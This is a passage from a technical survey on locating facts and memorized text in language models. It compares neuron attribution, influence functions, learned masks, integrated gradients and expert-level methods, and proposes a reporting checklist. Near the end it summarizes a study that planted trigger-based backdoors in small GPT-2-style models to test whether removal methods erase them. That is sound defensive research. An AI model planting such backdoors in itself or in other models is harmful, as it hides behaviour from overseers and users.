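Yu and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons were necessary by setting 100 of them to zero and measuring the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. A lower percentage means that the neurons mattered more.

| Model and task | Neuron attribution | IA-Neurons, influence functions | IA-Neurons, gradient similarity | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
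| OPT-125m, AVeriTeC | 67.80 | 98.60 | 96.20 | 99.93 |
| OPT-125m, MNLI | 94.99 | 99.76 | 99.67 | 99.77 |
| OPT-125m, CoS-QA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.34 |
| Pythia-410m, AVeriTeC | 99.84 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.93 |
| Pythia-410m, MNLI | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 | 99.90 |
| Pythia-410m, CoS-QA | 99.84 | 99.75 | 99.75 | 99.65 |
| BLOOM-560m, AVeriTeC | 68.80 | 95.20 | 88.80 | 99.80 |
| BLOOM-560m, MNLI | 94.69 | 99.95 | 98.85 | 99.89 |
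| BLOOM-560m, CoS-QA | 99.67 | 99.75 | 99.92 | 99.48 |

Neuron attribution clearly beats random selection in four of the nine rows. In Pythia-410m it makes almost no difference, and on CoS-QA random neurons changed slightly more predictions in all three models. Pythia and BLOOM have the same number of FFN neurons, so the size of the budget doesn't explain why they differ. Yu and colleagues write that IA-Neurons stays within one percentage point of random selection, but on AVeriTeC in BLOOM-560m the gradient-similarity version is 11 points below random selection.

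The sufficiency test, which keeps a single neuron, found little difference between the methods. Across all nine combinations, no method beat random selection by more than about 1.5 points, and the one-point lead for OPT-125m on AVeriTeC is typical.

The design of the necessity test favours neuron attribution. The test sets neurons to zero on the test example, and neuron attribution scores neurons on that same example with zero as the reference state. IA-Neurons instead selects neurons for their importance to other examples. The test may also have zeroed fewer neurons for IA-Neurons, because several influential examples can share the same top neuron. Neuron attribution found most of the neurons that IA-Neurons found and many others, so IA-Neurons must have returned fewer distinct neurons, at least over the test set as a whole. If the duplicates occur within IA-Neurons' list for a single test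 example, the test zeroed fewer than 100 of its neurons on that example.

Yu and colleagues compared IA-Neurons only with random neurons. Another useful control would be the top neurons of randomly chosen training examples. If these did as well as the top neurons of influential examples, choosing examples by influence would have added nothing to the selection.

The methods agreed much less on training examples. The top 10% of examples ranked by NA-Instances overlapped by less than 20% with the top 10% from either influence functions or gradient similarity, while two random selections of that size would overlap by about 10%. Influence functions and gradient similarity also tended to return the same few examples for different test examples. On MNLI in BLOOM-560m, the top-ten lists for all test examples together contained only 30 different training examples, compared with 1,776 for NA-Instances.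 CoS-QA in OPT-125m was an exception, with 2,017 different training examples for influence functions and 325 for NA-Instances.

This repetition may be due to a shortcut. To save computation, Yu and colleagues took gradients only for the weights of the classification layer on top of the model, citing earlier evidence that this gives similar results to using all weights. If that layer is a single matrix, gradient similarity reduces to

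GS(z, x) = (e_z · e_x)(h_z · h_x)

where h is the model's final hidden state and e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label. A training example on which the model is badly wrong has a large e and can score highly for many test examples. The formula also contains no information about which FFN neurons produced the hidden state, so everything IA-Neurons reveals about neurons comes from the neuron attribution inside it.

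Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on only the highest-ranked training examples. Random selections of the same size gave better accuracy, which they attribute to the random examples being more diverse. But this tests how well the examples work as a small training set, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of one example on one prediction.

They also looked for examples that might have taught the models a faulty shortcut, concluding that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. In one of the three models, the top ten examples from NA-Instances had noticeably higher word overlap than random ones (0.23 against 0.16 on their measure). The other two models showed no difference.

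### What the conversions lose

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if a training example had counted more or less. IA-Neurons runs neuron attribution on the most influential examples, but doesn't use the estimated change to score neurons. Suppose the most influential text for "The capital of Ireland is" is an article about Dublin, and the model's predictions on that article depend mainly on a neuron for place names. IA-Neurons would return that neuron, even if it has little to do with how the model completes the prompt about Ireland. A language model also makes a separate prediction for each token of the article, so one would first have to choose which predictions to run neuron attribution on.

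NA-Instances measures whether two examples use the same neurons, not whether one influenced the other. An article about Paris may activate the same neurons as a question about Ireland's capital without having taught the model anything about Ireland. The method could still help researchers interpret a set of neurons, since the training examples that rely on them are more informative than a list of index numbers.

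### Dividing influence among the weights

Gradient similarity is a sum over all of a model's weights:

GS(z, x) = Σ_j (∂L(x)/∂θ_j)(∂L(z)/∂θ_j)

A neuron's share of the influence is therefore the sum of the terms for its incoming and outgoing weights, and computing it doesn't require collecting top neurons from other examples. Two papers from 2026 use related decompositions.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a component they have already located and look for the training examples that shaped it. They compute the influence function only for the component's own weights and replace the test loss with a measure f of what the component does:

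I(z) = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇f

For an FFN neuron, they suggest using its incoming and outgoing weights and taking its activation on chosen inputs as f. But the activation doesn't depend on the outgoing weights, so those weights have zero gradient and add nothing to the score. The method would find the training examples that shaped when the neuron fires, but miss those that shaped what it writes into the residual stream. Using the neuron's contribution to the answer's logit as f would include both kinds of examples.

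Their main experiments are on attention heads, particularly induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters after removing up to 10% of the training samples. Removing the most influential samples delayed the formation of these heads and duplicating them sped it up, while removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the fine-tuning test by Yu and colleagues.

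However, the samples that influenced one induction head also influenced others, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in the period under study were left out. An influential sample therefore doesn't identify one component, which is a problem for any method that infers location from training examples.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, come closer to a localization method. They build on *ExPLAIND* (2025), which divides the effect of each training update among training examples and weights. If an update subtracts u_j from weight j, the loss on a text x changes by

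L(x, after) − L(x, before) = −Σ_j Φ_j u_j

where Φ_j is the average gradient for weight j along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This is integrated gradients applied to weights, with their values before the update as the reference state. Since u is itself a sum of contributions from the training texts in the batch, earlier gradients and weight decay, one can isolate how much training on x itself lowered the loss on x through each weight.

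The equation is exact when the update is known, but the public Pythia checkpoints lack some of the data needed to reconstruct the actual updates. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated updates by inserting memorized texts into a batch, and left out the contribution of earlier gradients. Their scores therefore show how training on a text would have changed the model at a given checkpoint, which may differ from how it changed the model in the original training run.

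In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they added up the scores for 64 memorized sequences and set the highest-ranked weights to zero. Removing about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings, or roughly 16,000, stopped the model from reciting the sequences and raised the loss on other texts by less than 0.1. When they included the embeddings, most of the selected weights were embedding weights, and removing them damaged memorized and other texts alike. A weight can therefore account for much of the learning on a text without being a good target for making the model forget that text.

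The location also depends on how one adds up the scores. The memorized texts' own updates matched their gradients most closely in the FFNs, but the individual weights with the largest influence were mostly in attention layers. Setting a single attention head in the first layer to zero left only six of the 64 sequences intact and raised the loss on other texts by about 0.25. As with the 200 facts that Yan and colleagues searched for together, selecting weights for all 64 sequences at once may have found what the model needs for recitation in general rather than the location of any one text.

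## Putting the scores on common terms

Suppose two neurons in the same layer both have an activation of 1 on "The capital of Ireland is", and the model's score f for "Dublin" depends only on their activations a and b. If either neuron is enough to produce the answer, f = a + b − ab. If both are necessary, f = ab. Either way, f is 1 when both neurons are on and 0 when both are off. The table shows each method's score for neuron a, with zero as the reference state. Neuron b gets the same score.

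| Method | Calculation | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation size (output vectors of length 1) | a | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating one neuron | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, as in attribution patching | a · ∂f/∂a at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring one neuron when both are off | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Whole-layer integrated gradients | average of ∂f/∂a from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
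| Sparse mask | minimize 1 − f + λ(m_a + m_b) | keeps one of the two | keeps both if λ is small |

Training-data attribution has no row because it needs training examples, which this example doesn't include.

The best mask is the selection with the lowest loss. If either neuron is enough, the loss is 2λ for keeping both, λ for keeping one and 1 for keeping neither. For any λ between 0 and 1, the best mask therefore keeps one neuron, and it makes no difference which. If the two neurons were identical, gradient descent starting from m_a = m_b = 1 would lower both values to 1 − λ and stop. But this point is unstable, and the slightest difference between the neurons sends one value to 1 and the other to 0. If the model needs both neurons, the loss is still 2λ for keeping both and 1 for keeping neither, but it rises to 1 + λ for keeping one. The best mask then keeps both neurons when λ is below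 0.5 and removes both when λ is above 0.5.

Each method's score is correct. Ablation measures what neuron a contributes while b is on, and restoration measures what it contributes while b is off. If f has the form pa + qb + rab, ablating a gives p + r, restoring it gives p, and whole-layer integrated gradients gives p + r/2, halfway between them. Restoration minus ablation is −r, where r is the interaction between the two neurons. Running both ablation and restoration therefore shows whether the neurons are interchangeable or depend on each other.

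The choice of method also affects which neurons are selected. Suppose a third neuron c always adds 0.3 to f, so f is 1.3 with all three on, and each method can select at most two neurons.

| Case | Scores from | Selected neurons | f after removing them | f with only them on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | Ablation | c, and a or b | 1 | 1.3 |
| Either is enough | Restoration | a and b | 0.3 | 1 |
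| Both are needed | Ablation | a and b | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both are needed | Restoration | c, and a or b | 0 | 0.3 |

In this example, removing the neurons selected by restoration does more damage than removing those selected by ablation, while the neurons selected by ablation preserve more of the answer on their own. One might expect the opposite, since ablation scores come from removing neurons. The results differ from that expectation because the scores measure neurons one at a time and the tests change two at once.

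### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison fixes every choice that isn't part of the methods themselves, such as the prompts. We can then learn something about the model when ablation and restoration disagree, because the disagreement doesn't come from running them on different prompts.

All methods should run on the same facts or texts and the same wordings, with other wordings set aside for testing. Measuring specificity also requires prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is". Using the same items for every method is hard when one method is slow. Chang and colleagues had about 500 memorized texts for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Removing every neuron in turn would have taken 8.5 hours per text, or almost half a year in total on one graphics card, so they have no results for this method on that model.

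Methods can also differ in the quantity they target and the token positions they cover, and these differences are easy to overlook. In Chang and colleagues' formulas, integrated gradients divides up the probability of each token, while the pruning-based methods and the one-at-a-time removals use the average log-probability. The same neurons can rank differently under the two quantities. Their version of integrated gradients also scores a neuron only at the position where the model predicts the token, so it misses effects that start at earlier positions. The masks and removals, as written, change the neuron at every position.

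It's best to run the final test with at least two reference states, such as zero and the average activation, so that no method scores highest just because it used the same state during selection.

A budget should specify which neurons its percentage refers to, since "0.5% of neurons" can mean 0.5% of each layer, of the whole model, or of the neurons that are active on the prompt. Reporting several budgets also helps, because the order of the methods can change between them. When Chang and colleagues planted texts in known neurons of the largest GPT-2 and let each method select 0.1% of neurons, Hard Concrete found 47.5% of the right ones and Slimming found 35.4%. At 0.5%, Slimming was slightly ahead, with 69.5% to 68.0%. Methods that select every neuron above a threshold return different numbers of neurons for different facts, so one should first rank their neurons and cut the ranking at the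 shared budget.

Equal tuning effort means that each method gets the same number of attempts on the same development examples, which must not reappear in the test. The number of settings can still differ between methods, because some have hardly any.

Running time should have its own column, because a comparison that runs each method once can underrate the fast ones. Removing every neuron once takes 8.5 hours on one graphics card, which is enough time to train about 500 Hard Concrete masks on the same text. In that time, a researcher could average the masks from hundreds of random seeds, which might give a better ranking than any single mask.

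Finally, the comparison needs a random baseline with the same number of neurons in each layer as the method's selection. Chang and colleagues found that removing neurons from the bottom layer damaged the model's memory of all texts, and they left that layer out of their deletion test. If the baseline isn't matched by layer, a method could beat it just by choosing many neurons from the bottom layer. Matching the baseline by activation as well makes the test stricter, because a random neuron may be barely active on the prompt, and removing it would then have almost no effect.

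### Ranking within layers or across them

Selecting the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and selecting the highest-scoring neurons in the whole model can give very different sets, even when both use the same scores. Suppose a model has three layers of four neurons each, and the budget is 25%, or three neurons. Selecting by layer takes one neuron from each layer, while selecting across the whole model could take all three from the same layer.

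| Layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Selecting one neuron per layer gives the neurons with scores of 18, 8 and 6. Selecting across layers by raw score gives those with 18, 16 and 14, all from layer 1. If each score is first divided by its layer's total, as AMIG does, the highest values are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.42, which belong to the neurons with raw scores of 8, 6 and 5. None of these neurons are among the three selected across layers by raw score.

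Chang and colleagues tried both kinds of selection in their planting test. They had chosen the planted neurons at random from the whole model, but all their methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so selecting across layers picked hardly any from the upper ones. The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found.

| Method | Largest GPT-2, top 0.1%, per layer | Across layers | Pythia 6.9B, top 0.5%, per layer | Across layers |
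| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 49.8 | 82.3 | 55.8 |
| Slimming | 35.4 | 18.1 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 14.3 | 14.7 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 2.5 | 39.6 | 28.9 |
| Activation size × length of weight vector | 7.5 | 3.5 | 59.5 | 50.2 |

The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent, and the pruning-based methods stay ahead of the others in every column. But some rankings change. In GPT-2, integrated gradients is well ahead of activation size with per-layer selection and slightly behind it with selection across layers. In Pythia, Slimming overtakes Hard Concrete.

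Integrated gradients probably falls so far because of completeness, which requires the scores of a layer's neurons to add up to a large total when every text depends on that layer. Removing one neuron at a time avoids this requirement, which may be why its results hardly change.

Per-layer selection takes the same number of neurons from every layer, so differences in scale between layers can't affect the result. This makes it useful for comparing how well methods rank neurons within a layer, but it can't show at what depth a model stores something. To examine depth, Chang and colleagues removed the same total number of neurons from a single layer. In GPT-2, removing about 300 neurons this way erased less of the target text than removing 300 spread over 47 layers, except in the bottom layer, where removal also damaged other texts. A claim about depth needs a test of this kind, or a selection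 across layers with scores that mean the same thing in every layer.

### Features and experts

Comparing different kinds of units is harder because the budgets no longer count the same thing. To compare features with neurons, Chen and colleagues extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, which turns a vector h into a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list. They removed a feature by setting its activation to zero, reconstructing the vector, and replacing h with the result h′ in the model.

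The reconstruction is never perfect, even with all features present. If ĥ is the reconstruction before removing anything, and F is the probability of the right answer, the measured drop consists of two parts:

F(h) − F(h′) = [F(h) − F(ĥ)] + [F(ĥ) − F(h′)]

The first part is damage from the reconstruction, which setting a neuron to zero does not cause. Only the second part is the effect of removing the feature. Chen and colleagues measured the drop from the original model, so their results for features can include both parts. Measuring the drop from F(ĥ) instead would exclude the reconstruction damage.

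They also took their strongest features from the residual stream after the FFN. That stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so its features can carry information that this FFN didn't add. Removing the selected features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, compared with about 45% for the selected neurons. Removing features from the FFN's hidden vector, where the neurons are, lowered it by about 77%. Most of the gap therefore remains when both kinds of units come from the same place.

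The selection rules also differed. Features were kept if their activation was more than 0.3 times the highest, while neurons were selected by their attribution scores for the right answer. This difference probably favours the neurons, since ranking neurons by attribution usually works better than ranking them by activation. It is therefore unlikely to explain why the features had the larger effect.

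Counting one feature as equivalent to one neuron is a bigger problem. One feature can involve all 9,216 neurons of an FFN layer in Gemma-2 2B, so removing it can change thousands of activations at once. A fairer comparison would remove the highest-scoring neurons until this changes the hidden vector as much as removing the feature does, measured by ‖h − h′‖.

Another result suggests that the advantage isn't entirely due to the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues also split the hidden vector with independent component analysis, a much older statistical technique. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the autoencoder's features lowered the answer's probability by about 78%, roughly 1.3 times as much as removing the independent components. Removing the components therefore lowered it by about 60%, which is still more than removing the neurons did. Part of the gap may therefore come from using directions instead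 of single neurons, or from the reconstruction step.

One way to put both on the same scale is to convert features into neurons. Each feature has a vector that the autoencoder uses for reconstruction, with one entry per neuron. In an editing experiment, Chen and colleagues used the entries larger than 0.1 in absolute value to choose which output weights to set to zero. The same entries could rank neurons for a comparison at a fixed budget, but this gives up the main advantage of features, that they don't have to line up with neurons.

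In mixture-of-experts models, the natural unit is the expert, which is much larger than a neuron. These models replace the FFN in most or all layers with many smaller FFNs, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) located facts in two such models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight per token.

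Their method uses the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in some languages and not in others. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert, averaged over all tokens. They then selected experts with significantly more weight in the languages where the model was right. To avoid experts that handle language or question answering in general, they left out the first and last layers, subtracted each language's average, and excluded experts that ranked near the top for many questions.

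This gave an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The next table shows what percentage of previously correct answers became wrong when Bandarkar and colleagues switched off different sets of experts.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ones found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| The ones found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
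| The same number of random ones | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts found for another question are a better baseline than the random experts. The random experts came from the same range of layers but not in the same proportions, and a random expert processes only about 6% of tokens, so switching it off often changes nothing. The lead over both baselines may still be slightly too large, because Bandarkar and colleagues chose the cutoff for excluding general-purpose experts partly by looking at how it affected these success rates.

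A budget of 20 experts out of 5,760, or 0.35%, is hardly comparable to the 0.5% of neurons in other studies, although the percentages are similar. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, about 95% of them in its expert layers, so 20 experts contain roughly 350 million weights, almost three times as many as GPT-2 small. The 20 experts can also be a much larger share of the components active for a given token. The router selects 360 experts per token across the 45 expert layers, so if it would have selected all 20, switching them off removes more than 5% of the active experts.

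The reference state also differs. Bandarkar and colleagues switch an expert off by giving it the lowest router score in its layer, so the token goes to the next expert in the ranking. The located expert's output is therefore replaced with another expert's output rather than with zero. If the replacement can also supply the answer, the test misses the original expert's contribution. They found that the model sometimes corrected a wrong answer after experts were switched off, in 3.9% of cases for GLM-4.5-Air and 3.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they suspect that some facts are available by more than one route.

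To compare neuron-level methods with an expert-level method, a researcher could add up the neuron scores in each expert and rank the experts by their sums. This works reasonably well when all experts are the same size, but using sums to compare whole FFNs with attention heads would favour whichever has more neurons or dimensions. Expert scores can't be converted into neuron scores without further measurements, because an expert's router weight doesn't show which of its neurons matter.

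### Native and common settings

Using the same settings for every method can also be unfair, because a method may depend on a setting that the comparison removes. For example, most localization methods use prompts in a single language, so a strict comparison might require the same of Bandarkar and colleagues' method. They tried this on MultiLoKo, one of their datasets, using up to 11 English wordings of each question instead of 31 languages.

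| Model | Prompts | Questions with located experts | Experts per question | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 31 languages | 125 | 15.2 | 50.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11 English wordings | 47 | 9.7 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 languages | 102 | 9.1 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11 English wordings | 56 | 9.4 | 18.2% |

With English prompts only, the model more often answered every wording correctly or none, which left nothing to contrast. The smaller number of experts may explain some of the weaker effect in GLM-4.5-Air, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the number of experts is almost the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from using one language and how much from having fewer prompts. A run with 11 languages would help separate the two.

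A comparison that allowed only English prompts would therefore measure a weakened version of the method. A learned mask would also be weakened if it had to return 16 neurons per layer after training had kept hundreds. But if every method uses its own settings, the results may again differ for reasons unrelated to the methods.

The best solution is to report both a native run and a common run. In the native run, each method uses the prompts, reference state and selection rule that its developers recommend. In the common run, all settings match across methods as far as possible. Both runs should use the same final test, with the same test prompts, target quantity, budgets and baselines, because the test defines what counts as success.

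If a method leads in both the native and common runs, its lead doesn't depend on the settings. If it leads only in the native run, the next step is to change its settings one by one until the lead disappears. The advantage may have come from a better reference state, which other methods could adopt. Sometimes no common run is possible. Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't compare their results directly with those of an earlier method for locating experts, because that method switches experts off to find them, while theirs does so only to check the result.

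### A checklist for reporting a location

A statement such as "the fact is in these 30 neurons" leaves out most of what another researcher would need to check it. A complete report specifies the knowledge, the kind of claim, the units, the budget and the measurement procedure. The table presents these items as a form, with a made-up example.

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The knowledge and the prompts that test it | Ireland's capital is Dublin; 12 wordings for selection, 8 others for testing |
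| Control prompts | Capitals of 50 other countries; other facts with the answer "Dublin" |
| Kind of claim | Causal: the neurons are necessary |
| Units, and where they are | FFN neurons in all layers except the first |
| Target quantity and token positions | Log-probability of "Dublin"; neurons scored at every position of the prompt |
| Localization method and its reference state | Whole-layer integrated gradients from zero, 20 steps |
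| Budget and counting rule | 10, 30 and 100 neurons in total, ranked across layers |
| Tuning and running time | Five settings tried on 20 other facts; 10 minutes per fact |
| Test | Set the neurons to zero, then to their average activation |
| Baselines | Random neurons with the same layers and similar activations; neurons found for other capitals |
| Result | Change on test and control prompts at each budget, with the spread over facts |

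The right test depends on the kind of claim. A representational claim requires comparing a probe on the selected neurons with probes on other groups of the same size. A claim that knowledge can be edited in a region requires repeating the same update in other regions of equal size. For a causal claim, the report should also state whether the test removes the selected neurons or keeps only them, since the two tests can rank selections differently.

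It's best to fill in everything except the result before running the experiment, so that the budget and controls can't depend on the outcome. When two studies disagree about a location, readers can compare their forms line by line. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of features with neurons, the lines for units, localization method, budget and test all differ. Someone who wants to know why the features had a larger effect could first change the test to measure the drop from the reconstructed vector, then match the size of the change, and only then try other ways of selecting the neurons.

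## Tests on planted and naturally memorized text

Chang and colleagues compared five localization methods: Hard Concrete and Slimming, which learn masks; Zero-Out, which removes one neuron at a time; integrated gradients; and activation size multiplied by the length of the output weight vector. In the INJ (injection) test, they trained a new sentence into weights they had chosen and counted how many of those weights each method found. In the DEL (deletion) test, they removed the neurons that a method had selected for a naturally memorized text and measured how much of the text the model forgot. Only INJ has a known correct location, but its memory is artificial.

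### Planting a sentence in known weights

INJ uses 156 definitions from ECBD-2021, a dataset about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predates 2021. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues randomly selected 1% or 0.1% of the FFN output weight vectors across the whole model. They trained only these vectors on the sentence until the average loss fell below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% per token. They used a separate copy of the model and a new random selection for each sentence, so testing four models at two injection ratios required about 1,250 fine-tuned copies.

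The score is recall, the fraction of planted neurons that a method selected. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with 6,400 FFN neurons each, so an injection ratio of 0.1% means 307 planted neurons. When each method could select 0.1% of the neurons in each layer, recall ranged from 7.5% for activation size to 47.5% for Hard Concrete, compared with 0.1% for random selection.

The random draw puts an average of about 6.4 planted neurons in each layer, but some layers get three and others ten. Even a perfect method would therefore find only about 81% of the planted neurons if it had to return six per layer. Selecting more neurons per layer removes this limit but includes more wrong ones. Hard Concrete found 209 of the 307 planted neurons (68%) when it selected 0.5% of each layer, or 1,536 neurons in total.

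The next table shows recall when methods rank neurons across the whole model, a setting in which a perfect method would score 100%. Each method selects a share of neurons equal to the injection ratio, so recall is also the share of selected neurons that are correct.

| Method | GPT-2 small, 1% | GPT-2 small, 0.1% | Pythia 2.8B, 1% | Pythia 2.8B, 0.1% | Pythia 6.9B, 1% | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
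| Hard Concrete | 46.6 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 45.6 | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| Slimming | 43.1 | 62.7 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Zero-Out | 24.0 | 57.4 | 10.1 | 16.4 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 10.3 | 36.0 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Activation size | 2.5 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 21.2 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Recall is higher at the lower injection ratio in all but one case, even though random selection does ten times worse at that ratio. Chang and colleagues suggest that information stored in fewer vectors is more concentrated, which makes those vectors easier to find.

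The results don't depend much on the choice of sentences. On GPT-2 small, extending the dataset to 328 sentences from 2021 to 2023 hardly changed recall.

### Deleting a text the model already knows

For DEL, Chang and colleagues used 105 texts that the largest GPT-2 had memorized and 505 for each of the two Pythia models. For each text not used for tuning, they set the selected neurons to zero, with a budget of 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the bottom one. They measured the share of suffix tokens the model still predicted correctly, for the target text and for the other memorized texts. The table shows the drop in this share, in percentage points, at the 0.5% budget.

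| Method | GPT-2 XL: target | GPT-2 XL: others | Pythia 2.8B: target | Pythia 2.8B: others | Pythia 6.9B: target | Pythia 6.9B: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
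| Activation size | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All five methods damage the target text far more than the others, so all of them find something specific to it. (GPT-2 XL is the largest GPT-2.)

Pythia 6.9B started at 99.7% accuracy, so it still predicted 42% of the target's tokens after losing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected. That may be close to complete forgetting, because the test gives the model the true preceding text at every step, and many tokens are easy to guess from that. Eichin and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, early in training, predicted more than 80% of tokens in texts it would later memorize, almost twice the share for control texts. An unmemorized text can therefore score above 40%. A better scale for DEL would run from the original accuracy down to the accuracy on similar texts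 that the model never memorized, instead of to zero.

The damage to other texts is uneven. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also found a small group of neurons involved in the order of both the zodiac signs and the planets. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of the literary works together, so the model may have learned them as related material. They leave open whether the methods fail to separate the texts or the model uses the same neurons for them.

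It is also debatable whether damage to related texts should count against a method. Someone removing one private address needs the others to survive, while someone studying how the model stores addresses would be glad to find neurons they share. Reporting the damage separately for related and unrelated texts would therefore help.

### How far the two tests agree

Chang and colleagues conclude that both tests rank the methods in the same order, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, and activation size last. The top of this ranking is well supported, since the two mask methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, erase more of the target than the other three in every model and at both budgets, and find more planted neurons in nearly every setting. One exception is GPT-2 small in the table above, where Zero-Out beats Hard Concrete at the lower injection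 ratio.

The bottom of the ranking is much less stable. With 0.1% of vectors planted and neurons selected per layer, activation size found more of the planted vectors than integrated gradients in both Pythia models. But in DEL, integrated gradients erased more of the target than activation size in all three models and both budgets, and did less damage to other texts. A researcher choosing between these two methods for a Pythia model would therefore pick a different one depending on which test they used.

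Whether Zero-Out or integrated gradients does better also varies. Zero-Out erases more of the target than integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL but less in Pythia 2.8B. However, Zero-Out finds more of the planted neurons in Pythia 2.8B when the ranking covers all layers.

The significance tests only compare the mask methods with integrated gradients, so they don't settle how activation size compares with integrated gradients, or how Hard Concrete compares with Slimming. The mask methods' advantage was significant in 47 of 48 comparisons for INJ and 11 of 12 for DEL, after correction for multiple tests.

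Activation size may do well in INJ because its score depends partly on the length of a neuron's output weight vector, and planting changes that vector. If training makes the vector longer, the planted neuron moves up the ranking, even though the score ignores which tokens the neuron promotes. Computing the score with the vectors' lengths from before planting would test this explanation.

### Equal budget and equal forgetting

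At a budget of 0.5% on Pythia 2.8B, Hard Concrete lowers the score on the target text by 53.2 points and on other texts by 10.5, while integrated gradients lowers them by 30.3 and 2.1. Hard Concrete is therefore better for erasing the target, but integrated gradients is better for sparing other texts, which it damages least in all three models and at both budgets. However, it also erases less of the target than the mask methods do, and a method can easily spare other texts by selecting neurons that have little effect.

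We can separate these two effects by comparing the methods at equal forgetting, where each method removes as many neurons as necessary to damage the target by the same amount. The published results allow a rough comparison. Hard Concrete at a budget of 0.1% erases about as much as integrated gradients does at a budget between 0.1% and 0.5%. We get the following estimates by linear interpolation between the two published results for integrated gradients.

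| Model | Points lost on the target | Lost on others, Hard Concrete | Lost on others, integrated gradients | Budget integrated gradients needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 34.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.33% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 29.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.42% |

Integrated gradients keeps its advantage only on Pythia 2.8B. On the other two models, it seemed more specific at equal budgets because it had erased less. Hard Concrete also needs only about a quarter of the neurons, which matters if the goal is a small set. These results are averages over texts, and the real curve may not be straight. A proper test would, for every text, remove neurons in the order each method ranks them until the model's accuracy on that text falls to a fixed level, and then measure the damage to other texts.

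Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, reran all five methods on small GPT-2-style models that they trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text. They altered some of the training sequences by adding either noise, which shifts a few tokens by one, or a backdoor, which turns the sequence into a single repeated token after a trigger. They knew which sequences they had altered but not where the model stored them, so this is a deletion test like DEL. The table shows the percentage of altered sequences that four-layer models still reproduced, followed by performance on other data (accuracy for number sequences and perplexity, where lower is better, for language).

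| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Language, noise | Language, backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Slimming | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Zero-Out | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
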